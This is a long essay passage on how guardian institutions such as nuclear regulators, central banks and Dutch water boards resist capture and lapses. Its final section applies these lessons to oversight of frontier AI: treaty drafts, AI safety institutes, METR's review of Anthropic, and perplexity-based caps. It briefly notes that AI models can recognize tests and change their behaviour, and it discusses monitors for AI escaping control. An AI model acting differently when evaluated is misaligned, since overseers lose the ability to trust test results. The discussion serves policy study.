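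Nolan McCarty's work suggests that regulators of very complex industries sometimes fail because they lack expertise, not because they collude with companies. Moss and Carpenter infer that, if he is right, dividing the regulator, a remedy for bribery, is unlikely to help and may do harm. Suppose a country has 20 engineers who can judge a reactor design and are willing to work for the government. If it divides them between two agencies, each may have too few to check a company's calculations, and both will rely more on what the company tells them.

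Companies can also exploit the division if they can choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed the legal form of its bank, which moved it from the main regulator of national banks to the smaller Office of Thrift Supervision. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office. Division is safer when each agency's jurisdiction is fixed and each keeps a core of its own experts. Having two bodies do the same job is a different device, used to catch mistakes.

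Limits on later employment address the unspoken bargain in which officials are lenient toward an industry in the hope of a job there. A short ban does little to weaken that incentive. Suppose an official could earn an extra $100,000 a year in industry for 20 years. At a 5 percent discount rate, that is worth about $1.25 million today. A two-year wait removes the first two payments, worth about $186,000, and leaves 85 percent of the total value.

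A lifetime ban would remove it, but would also discourage good people from joining. A reactor engineer barred from the nuclear industry may have to give up the profession. The government would have to pay more to recruit such people, and would get fewer who knew how plants run.

McCarty suggests giving key staff training and careers that do not depend on the industry. Universities, national laboratories and a senior technical grade inside the agency could help. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's comparison of American agencies gives this some support. The agencies that had built their own scientific expertise were more independent of the businesses they regulated. But he compared only a few agencies, and the more independent ones, such as the Centers for Disease Control, also faced weaker opponents than a gun or nuclear regulator does.

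### Independence from whom?

Insulating a guardian from politicians can leave it more dependent on industry. *Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator* (Faure-Grimaud and Martimort, 2007) models this by comparing a regulator who is replaced by each new government to one who stays in office whoever wins. A company can make a deal with the permanent regulator before an election, but it can bribe the replaceable one only afterwards, when both know who is in power.

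The early deal is cheaper because the cost of hiding a bribe rises faster than the bribe itself. Suppose that hiding a bribe of *b* costs *b*²/20, and that two parties are equally likely to win. A company that needs the regulator's help only under one of them might pay 10 if that party wins and nothing otherwise. Hiding the 10 costs 5, so the average cost is 2.5. If the company instead promises a permanent regulator 5 whoever wins, the average bribe is the same but hiding it costs only 1.25. Because this deal is cheaper, the government has to do more to keep the regulator honest.

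Independence was still better in the model, because policy no longer swung with every election and the gain from stability outweighed the added cost of preventing capture. The cost might outweigh the gain in an industry with a few rich companies and no organized opponents. The model also covers only bribery. An independent regulator may come to adopt the industry's views simply because it still hears from companies but no longer from politicians.

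Length of service raises a similar conflict. A specialist who stays for 20 years knows what a dangerous plant looks like, but also knows plant managers and their families. A strict limit on service breaks up these friendships, but the institution also loses the specialist's skill.

An institution can break its staff's personal ties to a particular company without losing their experience by moving them to other posts within the institution. The NRC has long limited how many years a resident inspector, who works full-time at a reactor site, may spend at one plant, but the inspector can move to another plant and stay with the agency for a whole career. These moves don't change an outlook that the whole industry shares, and they are hard on inspectors' families, which may drive skilled people away.

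Founders have to judge whether politicians or companies pose the greater danger to the guardian's mission. Where governments badly want the hazardous activity, as with nuclear power in Japan, insulating the guardian from politicians matters more. Where the companies are richer and better informed than anyone else, the guardian needs elected allies, so cutting it off from them would be a mistake.

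### What central banks can and cannot show

Central banks provide the best measurements of whether insulation works. The reason for making them independent is also a problem of keeping promises. A government that has promised low inflation gains from breaking its word, because prices that rise faster than people expected give the economy a temporary lift. Economists write the government's yearly loss as

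½*π*² − *b*(*π* − *π*ᵉ),

where *π* is inflation, *π*ᵉ is what people expected and *b* is how much the government values the lift. Once expectations are set, the loss is smallest when *π* = *b*. But people can work this out, so they expect *b* as well. If *b* is 4, the country gets 4 percent inflation and no lift at all.

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed that a government hand monetary policy to a central banker who cares less than it does about the lift the economy gets from surprise inflation. If *b*, the weight the banker puts on that lift, is 1, inflation falls to 1 percent and the country loses nothing on average, though such a banker will also do less to soften a recession. The founders of a guardian institution face much the same temptation as a government with inflation. They promise strict safety before anyone builds a plant, but once it is built they would rather not close it.

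In rich countries, central bank independence seemed to help keep inflation low. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers reported in 1993 that inflation from 1955 to 1988 averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and over 7 percent in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. They found no sign that independence slowed economic growth.

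Later work complicated this lesson. Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that in developing countries, inflation was higher where the central bank's governor was replaced often but was not linked to the bank's legal independence, so what governments did mattered more than what the statute allowed. Adam Posen argued that even in rich countries, a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation produced both low inflation and an independent central bank, and that the law was not the real cause. If he is right, an insulated guardian institution will last only where a powerful group wants what it provides, and few powerful groups depend on the absence of nuclear accidents for their income.

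Inflation figures also come out every month. Suppose monthly figures, expressed as yearly rates, scatter around their average by 3 percentage points. The average of twelve of them has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is usually small enough to distinguish a bank that delivers 4 percent inflation from one that delivers 2. By contrast, confirming Rasmussen's estimate of the risk of a meltdown would take about 60,000 reactor-years. The public can therefore give a central bank much freedom and still catch it failing, but it cannot do this with an institution whose job is to prevent a disaster.

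The Federal Reserve has had both kinds of task. In the two decades before 2007, it kept inflation low. From 1994 it also had the power to restrict abusive mortgages nationwide, which might have made a financial crisis less likely. It made only modest use of that power until the summer of 2008, when the crisis was already under way. The same long terms and secure income applied to both tasks, but only inflation had a monthly figure that everyone could check.

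## Checking, renewing and backing up the guardian

Congress can repeal any law that protects a guardian, and the Supreme Court can strike one down, as it did in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Some planners therefore assume that protection will sometimes lapse, and ask how soon someone would notice and what would protect people in the meantime.

### Planning for failure

American nuclear weapons production left behind contaminated land that will stay dangerous for centuries or longer. *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000), a report by a National Research Council committee of scientists, examined who would look after it. The Department of Energy thought that 109 of its 144 sites would probably never be clean enough for unrestricted use. It planned to rely on fences, monitoring and legal limits on land use, in many cases indefinitely, but the committee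 headed one of its findings "Institutional Controls Will Fail".

One reason was what the National Research Council called the atrophy of vigilance. More than 8,000 tankers had passed through the port of Valdez in Alaska without a catastrophe before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. By then the Coast Guard had cut costs, its radar was weaker, and its staff were not watching it. Legislators' promises were no more reliable. The 1982 law on nuclear waste guaranteed Nevada federal money for its own research into whether a proposed repository there was safe. Congress ended that guarantee within ten years, with little debate.

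The National Research Council committee advised the Department of Energy to remove contamination where it could, isolate it where it could not, and rely on human vigilance only as a last resort. Where waste had to stay, the committee preferred conspicuous sites, such as nuclear historic parks, because people forget hidden hazards. It also wanted today's cleanup to leave later generations able to redo the work.

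Applegate and Dycus (1998), in *Institutional Controls or Emperor's Clothes?*, noted that federal rules for waste repositories and uranium mill tailings let planners count on guards, inspections and maintenance for at most 100 years. People had already used one waste mound as a dirt-bike track, and Applegate and Dycus wanted every plan that relies on such controls to include an analysis of what would happen if the controls failed.

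The committee's evidence consists mostly of failures that other researchers had chosen to study, so it cannot show how often institutions fail. The committee acknowledged that some arrangements had worked better than others over periods of up to a century. It also acknowledged that nobody yet had a method for assessing institutions the way engineers assess a repository.

### How often is the guardian out of order?

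Suppose a working guardian has a chance *h* of lapsing each year, and each lapse lasts *d* years before someone repairs it. On average it works for 1/*h* years and is then out of order for *d* years. The share of time it is out of order is therefore

*d*/(1/*h* + *d*) = *hd*/(1 + *hd*).

If *h* is 2 percent and *d* is 10, the guardian works for 50 years and lapses for 10, so it is out of order about 17 percent of the time. If repair takes only two years, the share falls to about 4 percent. If lapses still last ten years but there is a second, independent guardian, both are out of order at once about 3 percent of the time. Noticing and repairing lapses quickly can thus help almost as much as adding a second institution.

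The 3 percent figure assumes that the two guardians lapse independently. That assumption would fail if half of each guardian's lapses had a cause that disabled both, such as a government cutting both budgets.

| Share of time with no working guardian | Lapses last 10 years | Lapses last 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| One guardian | 17% | 4% |
| Two, fully independent | 3% | 0.1% |
| Two, with half their lapses in common | 10% | 2% |

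A third guardian with the same weakness would lower the 10 percent only to about 9 percent. Guardians can share a weakness if they recruit from the same companies, rely on the same data or depend on the same funder. When Chubu Electric manipulated its earthquake figures, any number of reviewers could have relied on them and reached the same wrong answer. The president and Congress decide the budgets of both the NRC and the inspector general who investigates it.

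The formula treats *h* as constant, so it leaves out any effect of the lapse on the hazard. But a company or government with something to hide may wait for a lapse before acting.

Repair also cannot begin until someone notices the problem. Blundell (2024), in *The Platypus Philosophy and Long Term Hazard Management*, describes a store of heat-producing nuclear waste where a change to the ventilation raised the temperature by about 1°C a year. Operators checked it every week, but the weekly rise was only about 0.02°C. The thermometer was accurate to 0.1°C at best, and the temperature varied by 2°C with the seasons, so each check looked normal. After five years the waste was on course to exceed its safety limit. The operator then turned to an old cooling system that nobody had needed for over ten years, and found that workers had removed some parts and let others deteriorate.

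### The case for duplication, and against it

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that governments were wrong to treat all duplication as waste. He began with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes his central claim, taken from the mathematician John von Neumann, that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. If a task has 100 steps that each work 99 percent of the time, all of them work only 37 percent of the time. If every step has an independent backup, the figure rises to 99 percent. Duplication also exposes mistakes, because agencies doing the same work can compare their answers.

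Engineers have learned how easily supposedly independent backups can fail together. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes how a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1996 a software error shut down the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket, and the backup had the same fault because it ran identical software.

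Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at nuclear sites might make the sites less secure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, explains Sagan's three reasons. First, one fault can disable every layer of protection. Second, people check less carefully when they know that others are checking too, which may be how more than 100 reviewers missed a fault in NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Third, people who feel safer take more risks.

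Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, replied that nobody had public data on how strong these effects were. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then about 84 percent effective, but six are useless. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) assumed instead that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of what remains. Protection then rises to about 92 percent with five guards and declines only slowly after that. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation cannot supply the missing data.

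Those who supervise a guardian can also shirk. In the model in Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, several legislators can each spend resources to investigate an agency, but whatever one learns leaks to the others. Each has a reason to wait for someone else to investigate, so together they may investigate less than they would all like.

Landau's argument holds only to the extent that the backups are independent, and Sagan's examples suggest that planners overestimate their independence. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) point out that identical parts save the most in design costs but share any design error, so the cheapest duplication is the most suspect. A second institution is worth more if it has its own data and methods and reaches its conclusion before it sees the first one's. It also needs its own experts, who may be scarce.

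### Visiting inspectors

A cheaper way to get a second opinion is to invite outside reviewers. The IAEA sends teams of foreign regulators to compare a country's nuclear regulation with international standards. According to ONR's *IAEA Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) missions to the United Kingdom*, the reviews are divided into modules, and Britain completed most of them over three missions. A government can therefore postpone the review of awkward subjects.

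A team visited Japan for six days in June 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima accident. The IAEA later recalled that the team had commended the country's updated laws and institutions. A Japanese regulator quoted in *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016) said the team had also raised problems with inspections, but that Japan never acted on them.

The next review, in 2016, had more effect. Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority received 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions, and the government drafted legislation in response. A follow-up team found that inspectors could now enter nuclear facilities unannounced at any time, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The reviewers had no more power than in 2007, but the government was more willing to listen after an accident.

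The IAEA also reviews how companies run their plants. At 35 follow-up visits between 2012 and 2018, it judged that operators had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on over 95 percent of its findings. This shows that operators take the advice seriously, but the count is the agency's own and doesn't measure how much safer the plants became.

American nuclear companies set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its teams, which include staff from rival companies, evaluate each plant about every two years and give it a grade. INPO shows the industry's chief executives how their plants compare but does not publish the grades. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. The companies have a strong motive to police one another, because an accident at one plant could close every plant. In 1980 a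 typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its oversight over the same years.

Peer pressure also seems to need a regulator's backing. INPO had complained for years about the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the board of the company that ran the plant, and the chief executive soon left.

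Inspectors general work inside the US government but have some independence from the agencies they investigate. They can demand documents and report to Congress, but they cannot order an agency to change. Their criticism can also come late. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's inspector general published his ten months after workers found the hole. Their independence is fragile too. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

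### Mock attacks and devil's advocates

Exercises can give a guardian some of the feedback it lacks because disasters are rare. In the 1990s the NRC's mock attacks revealed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the nuclear plants it tested, even though the plants had months of warning. Bunn notes that defenders always know when they are being tested, so good results may overstate how well they would perform in a real attack and are less informative than bad ones.

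Mock attacks are informative only if nobody cheats. In 2004 DOE's inspector general reported that guards at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee that stores highly enriched uranium, had seen the plans for mock attacks in advance. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the plant's fences and reached the building that held the uranium. Some of the cameras were broken, and the guards had grown used to false alarms. An unannounced test might have found both problems, but surprising armed guards is dangerous, which is one reason to warn them.

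An institution can also appoint people to argue against its prevailing view. Israeli military intelligence created a unit to do this after failing to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973. According to Israeli press reports, the unit's head warned several times in the weeks before the Hamas attack of October 2023 that Hamas might start a conflict, but commanders did not change their assessment. One case doesn't show that such units are useless, since the public might never hear about the mistakes they corrected. But experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues suggest that people think harder about objections from someone who really disagrees than from someone assigned to disagree. Hiring and protecting actual dissenters may therefore work better than assigning the role.

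### Outsiders with rights

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more permanent check in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They would give a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the same right to take a company to court. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. If the group were won over, a rival group could expose this and compete for the seat.

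The closest evidence from a safety regulator comes from American coal mines, where miners' representatives may accompany federal inspectors. Alison Morantz found that unionized mines had substantially fewer serious injuries and deaths than comparable mines without unions. But miners go underground every day and can recognize an unsafe roof. A group that represents the public against a remote hazard has less information and may lose interest. The National Research Council wanted citizens' groups to have stable funding or rewards for finding lapses, but warned DOE never to make these groups the main safeguard, because their vigilance fades too. Some guardians also handle secrets they cannot share with outsiders.

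### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends an agency or its powers on a fixed date unless legislators renew them. It forces legislators to review an institution they might otherwise ignore, and it can remove one that no longer does its job. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and most American states followed within a few years. Several later dropped or suspended their laws because the reviews took a lot of work and led to the abolition of few important agencies.

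The greater danger for a guardian is that it expires by accident. If it must be renewed every five years and each renewal has a 95 percent chance of passing, its chance of lasting a century (20 renewals) is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. In July 2023 the US government lost its authority to enforce security rules at more than 3,000 high-risk chemical plants. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the deadline passed. Two years later Congress had still not restored the authority.

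A safer clause would require a public review on a fixed date but let the guardian continue if legislators did nothing. The expiry date could apply to the guardian's procedures instead, so that officials had to justify old rules or lose them, though essential safety rules would need an exemption.

### The Dutch water boards

The water boards that maintain Dutch dikes are the usual example of a guardian that can last. The oldest date from the thirteenth century. The boards levy their own taxes, and the people who live behind the dikes elect most of their members.

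Their history includes long lapses. In 1421 the sea broke into the Grote Waard, a large area of farmland near Dordrecht whose dikes had been neglected during a civil conflict. People later reclaimed much of the land, but part of it, the Biesbosch, remained wetland. In 1953 a storm flood killed 1,836 people in the southwest of the country. Johan van Veen, an engineer at the national water agency, had warned for years that many dikes were too low. After the flood, the national government set much stricter standards and paid for huge new barriers. Mergers have reduced the number of boards from about 2,600 in 1950, many of them small and poor, to 21. When inspectors checked the country's main flood defences in 2011, about a third did not meet the standard.

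The boards have therefore lasted partly because others corrected them. The national agency gave a second opinion, although the government ignored it until after the flood, and regular inspections now reveal weak dikes before they fail.

Anyone who studies only surviving boards will also miss what happened to places like the Grote Waard. Suppose founders create 1,000 identical institutions, each with a 1 percent chance of ending in any given year. After 500 years, about seven will remain by luck alone. Visitors might credit the survivors' rituals or constitutions, even though the institutions that vanished had the same ones.

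A fairer test compares survivors with failures, as Elinor Ostrom did in *Governing the Commons* (1990) for communities that share water, pasture or fisheries. In the communities that lasted, users generally had a say in the rules, and the people who checked compliance were users themselves or answered to them. The failed communities lacked several of the features common to the lasting ones. The water boards fit this pattern well, since the people who pay for a dike are also the people it protects.

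But Ostrom's communities had constant practice, and so do the water boards. High water tests a dike every winter, and a small leak gives the board a warning it can act on. An institution that guards against something nobody has experienced could have elections and taxes like the boards', but not these regular tests. It would have to test itself through exercises and outside inspections, and keep paying for them even in years when they found no problems.

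## What would strain the custodians of an AI settlement

No AI settlement exists. As of December 2026, no treaty limits how capable AI systems may become, and no international inspectorate can check what developers are building. Governments and companies have so far made voluntary promises, started talks and set up small institutes to test AI models.

### Promises without a custodian

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre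 expansion* that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. In early October the director of national intelligence took charge of a new AI task force, which had 120 days to report (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI, and a channel for AI incidents, after a summit in September. These could lead to a settlement, but they create no custodian. The European Union has a binding law that makes developers test their most capable models and report serious incidents, but Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that the law mostly leaves out systems that companies build only for their own use, which are often the most capable.

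### What treaty drafts would ask of a custodian

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that leading models had already passed. Inspectors would track AI chips and monitor any group of them more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify.

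To prevent drift, the custodian could revise the limits as methods improve. Rivalry between the two leading members is probably the best protection against capture, since neither would trust inspectors the other controlled. But rivalry would not help if both governments wanted weaker limits. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an AI settlement does not yet exist.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, divides the work among three bodies. A commission would set and enforce limits on computing power, an international laboratory would do advanced research, and a tribunal would settle disputes. This separates promotion from regulation, as the United States did for nuclear power in 1975. But the same governments would back all three bodies, so they could still pressure the commission to help the laboratory.

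Less ambitious proposals would not need a treaty at first. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose an international monitor that would look for signs of AI systems escaping human control, mainly in public evidence such as conversations that users have posted. They think steady funding from outside the industry would be the most valuable single measure. They rely on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, and have not tested their methods on a confirmed case.

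Mehta proposes a national clearing house for reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures. Company staff could serve in the groups that respond to these reports but would have to step aside when their employer was involved. Officials would revise the reporting rules at least once a year, and faster in an emergency, because fixed rules would soon be outdated.

### Two young institutes change course

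Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, criticized the decision to drop bias. Some critics also thought the government was trying to please the industry, because it announced the change on the same day as a partnership with Anthropic.

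The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. It had focused on severe risks from the start, and it kept studying whether AI systems could escape human control. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million research programme on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. By the end of that year it had tested more than 30 leading models. Ministers made the change openly, and the institute still covered catastrophic risks at least as well as before, so this looks more like adaptation than drift. People worried about bias did lose something, although other British bodies regulate discrimination and privacy.

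The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Its new duties included testing for "demonstrable" risks, assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that the administration thought burdensome. CAISI cannot require companies to report incidents, and Mehta expects its focus on innovation to interfere with any future duty to collect incident reports.

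The narrower focus is defensible because a small agency can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack more easily than it can measure a speculative danger. In September 2025, for example, CAISI published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But some of the worst dangers may be impossible to demonstrate until it is too late to prevent them.

CAISI has since become weaker. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a tiny office that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also recently asked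 its staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Informal supervision is especially hard for outsiders to check because it may leave no written orders.

In June a House committee approved a bill to put the federal AI security center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). American agencies created by statute have tended to outlast others, but a statute would not stop the White House from directing the center's work.

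### A few very rich companies

A custodian would oversee some of the most valuable companies in the world. In September 2026 Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a value above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, according to Basu. An adverse finding that cut the value of a $2 trillion company by 1 percent would cost its owners $20 billion. In Laffont and Tirole's model of bribery, if the official received half the value of each dollar the owners spent on a bribe, the official would have to earn at least $10 billion for an honest report to make refusing the bribe worthwhile.

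Pay is a more ordinary problem. In 2025 the British institute advertised research posts at up to £145,000 a year, while the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, nearly eight times the top advertised salary. Patent examiners, who favoured their future employers, could at most roughly double their pay by leaving.

Some experts accept lower pay for work they think is important. The British institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which gives it expertise that no outsider could quickly acquire. But these recruits may also bring the companies' assumptions with them, and some may still own shares in their former employers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists having no equity in the company as one of the conditions for an evaluator to be independent.

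### Evidence the public cannot see

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the best recent test of outside access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

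METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. The public cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

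Anthropic's reason for the deletions was that the information could help other developers move faster. The concern is serious, because publication might speed up the race that METR was measuring. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular deletion served.

METR's access was still useful. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of its report and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic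 risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic also interpreted its own rule. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argued from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

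Earlier reviews involved much less secrecy. In a pilot study of four companies, METR found little important redacted information (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but had removed nothing. But the reviewers had seen only a written report. Evaluators with deeper access learn more that a company wants to keep secret, so the public may see less of the evidence.

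None of this shows that Anthropic has captured METR. In May, METR (2026) publicly judged that one of Anthropic's reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. METR also has its own funding, with about $71 million in commitments over six months (METR's *Updates*). But a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wants Congress to subpoena the full report. A settlement could instead give its custodian a legal right to the evidence and let a second group of cleared experts review the conclusions and the deletions. The custodian would then need very good security, because it would hold every developer's secrets.

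### A limit that developers could work around

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers limit their models by a measure called perplexity. It shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its loss over *N* tokens is

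*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

and its perplexity is e^*L*. OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, its model of 2022. That is a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens each time. Its models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

Under the proposal described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), developers would agree on a series of limits and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Perplexity has one clear advantage over a cap on computing power. Developers can get around such a cap by using the same computers more efficiently, but more efficient pretraining would show up as lower perplexity.

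But after pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can make it much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives an example from the figures of Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had the same loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

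Such a cap might have done little to limit OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the company's pretraining scores barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress in between. Rules based on computing power had a similar problem. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws around the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to models that improve by reasoning for longer.

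Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated this gap using models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capabilities grew 52 percent as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would usefully delay progress but not stop it. A year's progress would take about 23 months, or somewhere between 16 and 34.

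Each developer would also measure its score on its own private code, so different companies' scores would not be comparable. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's reply raises the idea of evaluators inside the companies. A custodian could test every model on a secret collection of text and measure loss per character instead of per token, since companies split text into tokens differently. It would also have to test the finished models, or it could repeat the IAEA's mistake in Iraq of checking only what had been declared.

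### Where the nuclear comparison holds

AI inspectors would share some of the IAEA's problems. Governments could refuse them entry, give them selective intelligence or punish them for adverse findings. Inspectors could also lose track of a large stock of chips, as the IAEA did of Iran's uranium. But only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so a custodian could count many of them at the source.

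No material in AI is as revealing as highly enriched uranium, which has few civilian uses. The chips that run a hospital's software can also help train a dangerous model, so inspectors would need to know how chips are used as well as where they are. A thief who copies a finished model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

The computation a dangerous model requires also keeps falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA's members took six years to approve the Additional Protocol. If a limit on computation took as long to revise, nine halvings would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 512, and a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 2 × 10²¹ to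 block the same capability. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips.

Unlike uranium, AI systems can also react to an inspection. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can recognize a test and change their behaviour, a problem that access to a model's inner workings doesn't solve.

Finally, private companies do most of the leading work on AI, whereas the IAEA's agreements are with states. A government can order a company to admit inspectors, and a company has no army or seat on a board of governors to help it resist. But a government that sees its companies as a source of national power may protect them from inspectors, much as Japan's ministry protected nuclear power.

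Bollinger and colleagues suggest that instead of counting material, a monitor could watch the traffic to the computers that run advanced AI agents. This could work because the agents mostly run on computers owned by a few large cloud companies, but it would work less well as people run more capable models on their own machines.

### A custodian that abuses its power

A custodian strong enough to stop dangerous AI could also do great harm. If it knew what every large group of chips was computing, it could spy on companies for a favoured government. If it could ban research, it could silence critics by calling their work dangerous. Whoever controlled an international laboratory with the only advanced AI might gain power over every member state.

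Governments have feared before that an international authority would serve their rivals. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled the most dangerous nuclear activities and no state could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected the United States and its allies to control the authority. American intelligence later used UN inspections in Iraq for spying. Governments that know this may hesitate to admit AI inspectors with close ties to an intelligence agency, however useful the agency's information would be.

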